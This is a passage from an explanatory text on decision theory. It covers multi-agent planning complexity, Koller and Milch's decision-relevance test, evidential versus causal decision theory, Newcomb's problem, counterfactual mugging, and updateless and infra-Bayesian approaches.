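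Assuming independence greatly reduces the number of policies. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and 5 steps, Goldman and Zilberstein's formula for the general case gives 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies for each agent, a number with 47,713 digits. With independence and 10 local states, it gives 3⁵⁰, which has 24 digits but is still far too many to try one by one. If the rewards are also separate, each agent can work backwards from the last step and needs to calculate only 150 action values (10 states × 5 steps × 3 actions).

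| What each agent sees and affects | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent, which sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent, which sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents, which may affect one another's states and observations | NEXP-complete |
| Several agents with independent states and observations, but a joint reward | NP-complete |
| Several agents with independent states, observations and rewards | P-complete |

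The problem can be easier even with a joint reward. Goldman and Zilberstein show that if every action carries the same penalty and the robots have only one possible meeting place, such as the lander that brought them, each robot can plan its own shortest route there, which makes the problem P-complete. They left open whether independence makes the problem easier when the agents' combined observations don't reveal the full state.

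These classes describe the hardest cases, and many particular problems are easier. The results also concern problems in which the independence really holds. An agent that assumes independence where it doesn't hold makes its problem easier, but may then solve the wrong problem. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that in some domains independence is only an approximation. In their example of reconnaissance drones, each square on the planning map stands for a mile of airspace, so the planner can treat several drones in the same square as if they never got in one another's way. The independence in this example comes partly from choosing a coarse description of the world.

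### Testing whether one decision depends on another

To use this kind of independence, an agent first has to find it, preferably without solving the whole problem. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, devised a test for it that uses a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, decisions and utilities. The arrows into a decision come from the things the agent knows when it decides.

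In their main example, Alice wants to build a patio and considers poisoning a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden that blocks the view of the ocean. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can pay for a tree doctor. To decide, Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor, because it affects how likely the tree is to die. Bob does not need to know Alice's rule, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of surviving no longer depends on whether she poisoned it.

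Koller and Milch say that one decision *relies* on another if changing only the rule for the second can make an optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. To test whether Bob's decision relies on Alice's, we add to the diagram an imaginary dial that sets Alice's rule, with an arrow from the dial to her decision. We then look at the utilities that Bob's decision can affect, and ask whether we could learn anything more about what determines them from the dial's setting, given what Bob knows and does. If we could not, Bob can choose his best rule without knowing Alice's.

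We answer this question by tracing paths through the diagram. A known variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks the path, so knowing that the tree is sick blocks the path from the poison to the tree's death. When two arrows point into the same variable, the path through it is open only if the agent knows that variable or something it influences. For example, learning that the two separate coins from earlier matched opened the path between them.

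An agent may need to know the rule behind a decision even when it can see the decision. Koller and Milch show this with a simple card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. The second player needs to know the first player's rule for betting to infer anything definite about the card from the bet.

If the test finds no open path, one decision does not rely on the other, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If there is an open path, the decision relies on the other for some probabilities and utilities, but not necessarily for all. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets has the same form. The test is also fast, since the time to check every pair of decisions grows with the square of the number of variables in the diagram.

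If no decisions rely on one another in a circle, the agents can solve them one at a time, starting with those that don't rely on any others. A related paper, Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, looks for observations that an agent can safely ignore. Ignoring them can reduce the agent's number of strategies exponentially. In our example with ten observations, suppose each combines one of five useful signals with one of two irrelevant ones. Ignoring the irrelevant signal would reduce the 59,049 policies to 3⁵ = 243.

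We can apply Koller and Milch's test to the ticket game by drawing the choice on heads and the choice on tails as two decisions. If the diagram has a single utility for the agent's total gain, both choices point to it, and there is an open path from the rule for tails to the gain. But the total gain is the sum of what the agent gains on heads and what it gains on tails, with each counted as zero if the coin lands the other way. If we draw these two gains as separate utilities, each choice points to only one of them. This removes the path, so the agent can choose what to do on heads without knowing what it would do on tails.

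## What do the standard theories of rational choice assume to be independent of the choice?

Decision theorists assumed some kinds of independence long before Garrabrant called one of them orthogonality. They usually set out a decision as a table, with a row for each *act*, a column for each *state* the world might be in, and an outcome in each cell. *Act-state independence* is the assumption that the state of the world does not depend on the agent's act. It resembles the first condition of Definition 46, applied to every column. The second condition has no counterpart, because the act is supposed to affect the outcome within each state.

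The main theories disagree about what "depend" means here, and in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz attributes the biggest split between them to this disagreement. We get *evidential decision theory* if we require states to be probabilistically independent of acts, and *causal decision theory* if we require them to be causally independent.

### When states depend on acts

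In Savage's theory, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = P(S₁) × U(a, S₁) + P(S₂) × U(a, S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(a, Sₙ),

where U(a, S₁) is the utility of the outcome of a in state S₁. The probabilities are the same for every act. So if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it also has a higher expected utility. The first act then *dominates* the second.

Jeffrey showed how this can go wrong with the example of a nation that is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will do the same. Titelbaum gives the outcomes these utilities:

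| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. If war has probability p, arming is worth −100p and disarming is worth 50 − 100p, so the nation should disarm however likely war is.

But someone who believes in deterrence thinks that the choice changes p. Suppose the probability of war is 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming is then worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming is worth 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. The dominance argument assumes the same probability of war for both acts, so a nation that believes in deterrence cannot use it to choose between them.

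Savage knew about this limitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he analysed only decisions in which the options do not affect the probabilities of the states. His formula therefore does not apply to the decision in the table above.

### Evidential theory

The second calculation used Jeffrey's formula, which replaces P(S) with P(S given a). The two formulas give the same result if the act makes no difference to the probabilities of the states. Jeffrey's formula takes into account any difference the act does make, so his theory doesn't need act-state independence. It works with any set of states, as long as the act and the state together determine everything the agent cares about.

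Jeffrey's formula requires the agent to have a probability for each of its own acts, since calculating P(S given a) means dividing by P(a). The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent cannot predict what it will do while it is still deciding. James Joyce, who defends causal theory, replied that an agent may sensibly assign probabilities to its own acts, although causal theory does not need them.

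The theory is called "evidential" because it ranks each act by how good the news would be if one learned that the agent had chosen it. In the earlier example of the organiser who read the player's record, it would favour not pressing the button, because pressing it was bad news about the coin.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known example of such a case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99, whichever choice the agent makes.

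| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is money, the evidential values are

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

So an agent that follows evidential theory takes one box.

Causal theorists object that the agent's choice comes too late to influence what is in the box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing an idea of Robert Stalnaker's, replaced the probability of a state *given* an act with the probability that the state *would* obtain *if* the agent were to choose the act. The probability that the box would be full if the agent took both boxes, or only one, is the probability that it is full. If we call this probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so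 two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is.

Brian Skyrms reached the same result by dividing the facts into those the agent can influence and those it can't. For each possible state of the facts it can't influence, the agent calculates the expected utility of an act using probabilities conditional on the act. It then averages these values, weighting each state by a probability that does not depend on the act. This amounts to using Jeffrey's formula within each state and Savage's across states. David Lewis's states are *dependency hypotheses*, which are complete specifications of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now.

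Causal theory holds fixed only what the choice does not influence. If nuclear weapons deter war, the nation's choice influences whether there is a war, and a causal theorist would also use 0.1 and 0.8. The two theories use different probabilities only when an act is evidence about a state that it does not influence.

In Newcomb's problem the value at which the agent holds p fixed doesn't matter, but in other problems it does. In one that Gibbard and Harper discuss, a man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city by predicting where the man will be, and is good at such predictions. The more the man leans towards either city, the more confident he should be that Death will be there, so whichever one he settles on, the other looks better. If he could toss a coin whose result Death can't predict, he would at least have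 a plan that did not undermine itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such instability as an open problem for causal theory.

### Which independence makes dominance safe?

The main argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who does it gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets a thousand. If the only goal is to get as much money as possible, it is hard to see how the richer group could be irrational.

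Causal theorists reply that one-boxers had better options. Schwarz compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy, though not because of where they sit. A one-boxer who found a million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller amount. Causal theorists can also accept that it is rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction. They deny only that one-boxing is rational once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, would still take one box at that point.

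To argue for two-boxing, we can imagine that the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. Since the agent knows this in advance, it can follow the advice without hearing it, even if it has no such friend.

An evidential theorist can answer that this is another dominance argument. The friend picks the best act in each state, and the agent infers that this act is best overall. The same inference failed in the case of the nation and its weapons. A causal theorist will say that it failed there because arming influences whether there is a war, whereas nothing the agent does now can influence what is in the box. The two therefore disagree about whether dominance reasoning needs causal or probabilistic independence.

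I find the two-boxers' answer to the argument from wealth more convincing than the one-boxers' answer to the argument from the friend, but neither answer will persuade someone who starts from the other side's notion of independence.

 

Evidential theory can also, awkwardly, recommend paying a large sum to avoid free and relevant information. Suppose the predictor will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent following either theory will take both boxes once it sees the contents. If the predictor foresees this as reliably as before, the agent can expect only about $11,000. If the agent instead pays and then takes only the opaque box, it can expect $890,000.

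The dispute also arises in ordinary decisions, such as whether to vote. Schwarz describes a voter who values a win for candidate A at 100, a win for B at −100, and voting itself at −1. The election will be close, but the chance that it comes down to one vote is only about 0.0001, so the causal benefit of voting is at most about 0.02. If the voter also thinks that 1 or 2 per cent of A's supporters will make the same decision for the same reasons, deciding to vote is evidence that many others will vote too, and on evidential theory the voter probably should. The usual advice to consider only the case in which one's own vote decides the election therefore assumes that causal independence is enough to justify ignoring the other cases.

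Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the debate. Sjölander (2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*) thinks the debate has lasted partly because authors claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better".

### Cutting the choice off from its causes

Interventionist versions of causal theory use explicit causal models to work out what an act would bring about. Sjölander illustrates the method with the "smoking lesion", a fictional story in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the simplest version, which we use here, smoking does not cause cancer.

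The model has one equation for each variable. The equation for smoking has the lesion and other unnamed influences as inputs. To find out what would happen if an agent smoked, we delete this equation and set smoking to "yes" in all the others. The lesion stays as it was, because smoking is not an input to its equation. But the lesion no longer affects whether the agent smokes.

In Schwarz's example, smoking adds 1 unit of utility and cancer subtracts 10. Cancer has a probability of 0.8 among smokers and 0.2 among non-smokers, so the evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. After the deletion, cancer has the same probability whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is better by 1 unit.

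Deleting the equation is itself an independence assumption. In terms of factored sets, it makes the choice a factor of its own, and therefore orthogonal to the lesion. In the original model the two are not orthogonal, because the lesion influences the choice. The same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on a trait that also influences the agent's choice.

Christopher Hitchcock has openly defended something like this, holding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent should *pretend* that its act is free of causal influence. Garrabrant's proposal is similar, but its agent makes an assumption about what its choice has in common with the worlds it sets aside, rather than about where the choice comes from.

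The pretence raises a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, because it then seems that the agent could have chosen differently only if a law had been broken or the distant past had been different. A different past might have led to a different prediction. Gallow has proposed an interventionist theory meant to avoid both consequences, but Schwarz is not convinced that it succeeds.

Some evidential theorists try to get the same independence without cutting anything. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, an agent that notices the desire already has the evidence about its lesion, and smoking adds none. Given the desire, smoking and cancer are independent, so evidential theory also recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the "tickle" of desire that the agent notices. Ellery Eells applied the idea to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs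 and desires are supposed to explain both its choice and the prediction. The defence works only if the agent knows enough about its own motives. If the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides, the choice can still be evidence about what is in the box.

### Can better states restore independence?

Savage's formula went wrong about disarmament because war depended on the nation's choice. We can avoid this by choosing states that specify what would happen under each act. If we assume that arming never provokes a war that disarming would have prevented, three states are enough:

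| State | Probability | Arm | Disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| War either way | 0.1 | −100 | −50 |
| War only if the nation disarms | 0.7 | 0 | −50 |
| Peace either way | 0.2 | 0 | 50 |

The nation's choice does not affect which of these states is actual. Savage's formula now gives the same values as Jeffrey's, −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. Disarming no longer dominates, because arming is better in the second state.

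This method can require many more states. With two possible outcomes and ten acts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign an outcome to each act. The agent also needs probabilities that it could not fully determine from any record, since the nation can never both arm and disarm. If we allowed a fourth state, "war only if the nation arms", we could give it any probability up to 0.1 and adjust the others to keep the chances of war at 0.1 and 0.8. In this example, the adjustment would not change the value of either act.

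A deeper difficulty is that there may be no fact about what would have happened under an act the agent did not choose. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that, before anyone tosses the coin, neither "you would lose $99 if you took the bet" nor "you would lose $100 if you took the bet" is true. Both statements then have probability zero, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives this losing bet a value of zero, the same as refusing it. Definition 46 faced a similar problem about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed heads.

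Lewis avoided the problem by letting a state specify only the *chance* of each outcome under each act. In the disarmament example, a single state could specify that war would have a chance of 0.1 if the nation armed and 0.8 if it disarmed. This assumes less, but it still assumes that there are facts about what the chances would have been. Joyce's version allows even those facts to be indeterminate.

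Even if we accept all this, the new states are only causally independent of the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the only two states we need are "full either way" and "empty either way", and the choice is still strong evidence about which one holds. We could instead use the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever choice the agent makes, so they are probabilistically independent of it, and Savage's formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But these states depend causally on the choice. The contents of the box are already settled, so switching from one box to two would make a right prediction wrong.

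No set of states for this problem can be independent in both senses. If the agent's choice doesn't influence which state obtains, and each state together with the choice determines how much money the agent gets, then each state must determine whether the box is full. Since whether the box is full is correlated with the choice, the states are correlated with it too.

Savage's formula therefore recommends one box or two depending on how we draw up the table. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) similarly concludes that Savage's framework needs a further specification of whether to act evidentially, causally or in some other way. Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends two-boxing with either set of states, but only because the agent has already concluded that its choice cannot influence the prediction. Jeffrey worried that agents may sometimes be unable to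 identify any states that are independent of their acts. Such an agent can still use his formula if it knows how likely each outcome is given each act.

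## Should an agent ignore worlds it has learned are not actual?

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to treat facts the agent has not yet learned, such as whether the opaque box is full, but they agree that an agent should update on what it has learned, such as that a coin landed heads. Updating is usually harmless, because the agent observes heads in the sense of Definition 46. But Garrabrant cites two thought experiments that violate the definition, and in both, agents that update end up poorer on average than agents that keep the ruled-out worlds in the calculation. Decision theorists still dispute whether this makes updating a mistake.

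### A prize on the other side of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a perfectly honest being called Omega, which can predict what an agent would do even in a situation the agent never faces. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (In Nesov's version the request follows tails, but we have swapped the sides to match our other examples.) The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, so it has had no chance to promise anything, and it will never meet Omega again.

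| | Would pay after heads | Would refuse after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails | $10,000 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. An agent that has seen heads and considers only the heads row will refuse, because refusing is better there by $100.

The agent's choice does not affect how the coin lands, so it is orthogonal to whether the coin shows heads. But in the tails worlds the choice determines whether the agent gets $10,000, so it is not orthogonal to what the agent cares about there. The value of those worlds therefore does not cancel when the agent compares its options.

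Nesov adds that the coin might be deterministic and land the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe. Then almost no one receives the $10,000, so the agent can't justify paying on the grounds that a counterpart in another branch gets the money. The probability of 0.5 describes only the agent's uncertainty before the toss.

### A box that shows its contents

The other problem is Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. One box contains $1,000, and the other contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a prediction.

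*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* gives a workable rule for the predictor, which fills the large box if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. A simpler rule, filling the box if and only if the agent will end up taking it alone, fails for some agents. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million but only the large one on seeing it empty, the predictor would break this rule whether it filled the box or left it empty.

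Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99, and the agent always takes the $1,000 if the large box is empty. The two policies for a full box are then worth

- taking only the full box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- taking both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that sees the million and ignores the worlds with an empty box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both.

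The agent gets $1,000 in the worlds it ignores, whatever it would have done with a full box, so its choice is orthogonal to its gain in those worlds. The definition fails because the choice helps determine whether the box is full. The agent assumes it would have seen the million anyway, but it was likely to see it only if it would leave the $1,000 behind.

Evidential theory recommended one box when the boxes were opaque, but here it recommends both, because the agent already knows what is in the large box and its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If the predictor is infallible, evidential theory gives no answer, because an agent that sees the million has probability zero of taking both boxes, and one cannot condition on an event of probability zero.

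### Choosing without updating

Nesov published his problem on LessWrong, an online forum. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted a theory there in August of the same year that recommends paying. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a computer program that receives all its memories and perceptions as one input and must return an output. The agent represents each way the world might be as another program, which may run the agent as part of it. For each output it could return, the agent works out how the world programs would run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility.

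The agent never rules out a world program because of what it has perceived. It uses its input only to identify which of its possible situations it is now choosing for. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging starts the agent with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the agent on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if the output is to pay. If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of that same output and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts payment. Paying therefore leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, the same difference as before.

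Dai's agent can still safely ignore a world program that never gives it the present input and is "logically independent" of its output, without setting that program's probability to zero. Garrabrant's concept of observing an event, which came twelve years later and uses factored sets, is much the same idea.

If the ignored worlds are independent of the agent's output, an updateless agent behaves like one that updates. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Its prediction after a first red ball affects its score only in the sequences that start with red. In those sequences, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best prediction is a 4/9 probability of red, the same as an updating agent would give.

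The design has large gaps, which Dai acknowledges. The agent needs to know what would follow if its program returned a certain output, a mathematical question that it generally can't settle by calculation. Dai simply assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this.

### Is it rational to pay?

Both sides agree that paying is the better policy before the toss, but they disagree about whether that should still matter to an agent that knows the coin landed heads.

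One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed tails. Omega tells the agent that it would have handed over $10,000, but it predicted that the agent would have refused to pay on heads. The agent would then surely wish it were the sort that pays, and to be that sort of agent, it has to pay when heads comes up. Another commenter replied that the two results were equally likely only until Omega tossed the coin. The agent in Nesov's story has already lost the toss, and paying gives it no further chance of winning.

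This answer is correct about the agent's prospects, but those who would pay accept it, so it doesn't settle the matter. They evaluate the choice on heads as part of a policy, while their opponents evaluate it as an act in the actual world. As with Newcomb's problem, one can think it is good to be the sort of agent that pays and still deny that paying is rational.

A symmetric version of the game makes refusing look worse. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either result, while one that never pays gets nothing, so the case for paying no longer requires weighing a loss in the actual world against a gain in a world that isn't actual. Yet once the coin has landed, refusing still leaves the agent $100 better off, because the prize depends only on what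 it would have done on the other result.

An evidential theorist might say that the agent can expect to decide the same way on heads as on tails, so paying is evidence that it will get the prize. This argument works only while the two situations are alike. If Omega asks for $200 on tails instead of $100, the agent might well pay on heads and refuse on tails, so paying on heads is weaker evidence that it will get the prize. Under Definition 47, the agent consists of two subagents, each of which can give the other's side $10,000 at a small cost to its own. This has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not helping, but both do better if both help than if neither does.

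The most natural objection to paying is that the agent now knows more than it did, so it should choose by its new, better probabilities instead of its old ones. In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent doesn't refuse to learn, but responds to new information the way its past self would have wanted it to in that situation. Both the urn and the mugging fit this description, since the agent uses everything it has seen in the urn case and pays in the mugging because the coin landed heads.

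A stronger form of the objection is that the agent gives tails a weight it knows is no longer justified. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, considers a version in which Omega repeats the game on a single coin toss. If every round has Nesov's terms, paying in each round had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so an updateless agent will go on paying. After 50 rounds it has lost $5,000 and gained nothing, and it will never recover the loss. If Omega tossed a new coin for each round, an agent that always paid would soon be well ahead, and few people would find its behaviour strange.

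People disagree in a similar way about the version with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the agent, and their *functional decision theory*, which is close to Dai's, recommends taking only the full box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who does this leaves with a million dollars. He still calls it irrational, because someone who can see the million is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. As in the opaque version, he can say that one-boxers are richer because they had better options. But here the agent's options depend on what it would do with them, and one-boxers think the agent should take that into account.

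Another objection concerns predictors that reward the opposite behaviour. Suppose a second being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. An updateless agent can't easily dismiss No-mega on the grounds that it has met Omega instead, since meeting Omega is one more observation that it doesn't update on. Let p be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega, and suppose that it otherwise meets Omega. The policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

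Some commenters thought No-mega could be ignored because a third being that rewards the opposite behaviour is about as likely. That may be right, but it depends on the probabilities of beings the agent hasn't met, which an updating agent that has just met Omega doesn't need to estimate.

### Binding oneself and then updating

The LessWrong wiki's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* criticises causal and evidential theory as *dynamically inconsistent*, because an agent that follows either would agree to pay if asked before the toss but refuse afterwards. Nesov suggests that an agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it doesn't pay Omega. An updating agent should be willing to spend almost $4,950 on such a contract, which an updateless agent doesn't need.

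But an agent can update and still be dynamically consistent. Under *sophisticated choice*, a standard approach in philosophy, the agent predicts what it will later want to do and makes only plans it will carry out. A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that such an agent would not pay Omega, and that it would be consistent because it never planned to. Dai answered that if this agent could rewrite itself before learning how the coin landed, it would turn itself into one that pays. So the agent is consistent but wouldn't choose to keep its own decision theory. The commenter agreed that this seemed true and asked whether it was a defect.

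An agent that can bind itself may get most of the benefits of updateless choice without changing its view of what is rational. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* describes an agent that puts $1,001 in escrow before it looks at the boxes, and gets it back only if it takes one box. Taking both boxes would then leave it with $999,999 instead of $1,000,000, so it will take one. This works only if the agent understands the whole situation and has a chance to bind itself before it sees what is in the boxes.

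A causal agent also has to bind itself early enough to influence the prediction. If the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, the agent can cause the box to be full by binding itself today. If the predictor examined it yesterday, binding itself costs the agent $1,000 whatever is in the box. A causal agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would therefore choose to cooperate with predictors that make their predictions after the rewrite, but not with those that made them earlier. Such an agent would pay Omega if it had made a general commitment before Omega predicted its choice. An updateless agent would pay whether or not it had made one.

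The date seems arbitrary if paying is simply rational. It makes more sense if, as causal theorists think, a commitment is valuable for what it brings about. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the matter as "cooperating with your past self", which is separate from decision theory but makes the same recommendations. A causal theorist could accept that and still hold that refusing maximises expected utility. In Nesov's game, though, the agent's past self had never heard of Omega, so the agent has to follow a plan that its past self never made.

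One commenter on Soto's post would instead update on calculations but not on observations. An agent that does this pays Omega if the coin lands heads, but if Omega uses a distant digit of pi in place of the coin, the agent refuses once it has calculated the digit itself. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and the commenter was willing to lose some money for that. Soto doubts that there is a sharp distinction between the two kinds of information, and he points out that other agents may ignore it if they can gain by doing so.

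### When the original plan overlooked something

An updateless agent relies on its initial probabilities, which may have left out an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin examine this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice plays against a predictor that works out how she would respond to either move, then moves before she does. She gets 0 if she drives on and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it drives on, and −10 if they crash.

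If Alice would drive on no matter what she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor drive on, it drives on and she gets −1. As with the transparent box, how she would respond to seeing the predictor drive on affects whether she will see it do so. An updateless Alice therefore plans to drive on regardless.

Some predictors, however, are "crazy" and always drive on. If the predictor is crazy with probability q, the plan to drive on regardless is worth −10q, and the plan to swerve if the predictor drives on is worth −1. Alice should therefore be ready to swerve if q is more than 0.1. But suppose she makes her plan without ever having thought of crazy predictors. She sees the predictor drive on, which she had thought impossible, and only then considers that it might be crazy.

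A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan and crashes. An *open-minded* one reconsiders what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the plan that is best under that probability. If Alice decides the probability should have been one half, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves. She has revised her initial probability, but she hasn't updated in the ordinary sense, because she doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy.

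A normal predictor can foresee this and drive on just to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She will then swerve and get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can both always follow the best plan by its improved probabilities and always avoid being exploited in this way. They prefer that the agent follow the best plan, and accept that it can be exploited.

Soto regards this sort of trade-off as a general problem for updateless choice. An agent has to decide in advance how much its later actions may depend on what it learns. Greater dependence lets the agent respond better to its circumstances but also makes it easier for others to manipulate. Agents with different starting beliefs will make this decision differently, and in a game of Chicken, two agents that both commit early to driving on will crash. Soto says Yudkowsky believes that very intelligent agents would find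 a way to coordinate, but he isn't convinced. He argues that greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of itself.

Dai now has doubts too, and writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he is no longer sure updateless decision theory (UDT) is "even on the right track". One of his worries is that UDT assumes an agent without *indexical* values, which refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about what happens to *me*. People seem to have such values. Someone who has seen heads may care about their own $100 and not at all about the person they would have been on tails. The $4,950 is an average over both people, including the one they don't care about.

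Another of Dai's problems casts doubt on the argument that updateless agents fare better. Suppose a population has mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, nobody can tell which are which, and agents are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. The causal agents do better because they defect while most of their opponents cooperate. A commenter replied that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe it will act as they do. That explains the result but gives a causal agent in this population no reason to change.

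### Branches that have no chance of occurring

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Dai that later work supports the intuition behind updateless choice, though not the old ways of formalising it. Much of that work is her own, including *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents too small to describe the world in full. A hypothesis in this theory allows a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case. In an interview with AXRP (2021), she claims that the theory "basically solves" Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar problems.

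This is true only of some versions of these problems, because of a condition called *pseudocausality*. *Belief functions and decision theory* represents a hypothesis as a function that takes a policy and returns what could happen under it, roughly a set of probability distributions over courses of events. Suppose the function allows a distribution under one policy, and a second policy would act the same way in every course of events that has positive probability under that distribution. Pseudocausality requires the function to allow the distribution under the second policy too. So what an agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising cannot change what happens.

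Pseudocausality also assumes that a choice has no effect on some worlds, but this assumption is much weaker than setting the tails worlds aside. Both sides of a fair coin have a positive probability, so an agent can assume pseudocausality and still find that its choice on heads matters on tails. The assumption also suits an agent that has to learn from experience, since it can never test the effects of its behaviour in a situation it never reaches.

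The *Nirvana trick* shows which problems remain. We give the agent one hypothesis for each prediction that Omega or the predictor might have made, and add an imaginary rule that sends the agent to "Nirvana", with infinite reward, if it acts against the prediction. The agent plans for the worst case, so it never counts on this reward. It therefore evaluates each policy as if the prediction were correct, provided that a false prediction could be discovered.

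| Problem and policy | If the prediction is "pay" or "one box" | If the prediction is "refuse" or "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging: pay | $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging: refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent boxes, infallible predictor: take only the full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, infallible predictor: take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

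In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time, so an agent that would pay has a good chance of proving a prediction of refusal wrong. Paying is then worth $4,950 in the worst case, so the agent pays. The opaque version of Newcomb's problem works the same way, since the agent always gets to choose.

The trick fails with transparent boxes and an infallible predictor. If the predictor predicts that the agent would take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty, and the agent never gets to show that it would have taken only the large box had it been full. The agent has to allow for an empty box whatever its policy, so both policies have a worst case of $1,000 and it has no reason to prefer one box. Pseudocausality excludes the problem as Drescher's one-boxers understand it, in which being willing to leave the $1,000 guarantees the million.

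Any nonzero chance of error, however small, brings the problem back. If the predictor fills the box by mistake one time in a hundred, an agent that would take one box sometimes proves a prediction of "both" wrong, and the infinite reward removes that hypothesis from the agent's worst case. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the earlier calculation.

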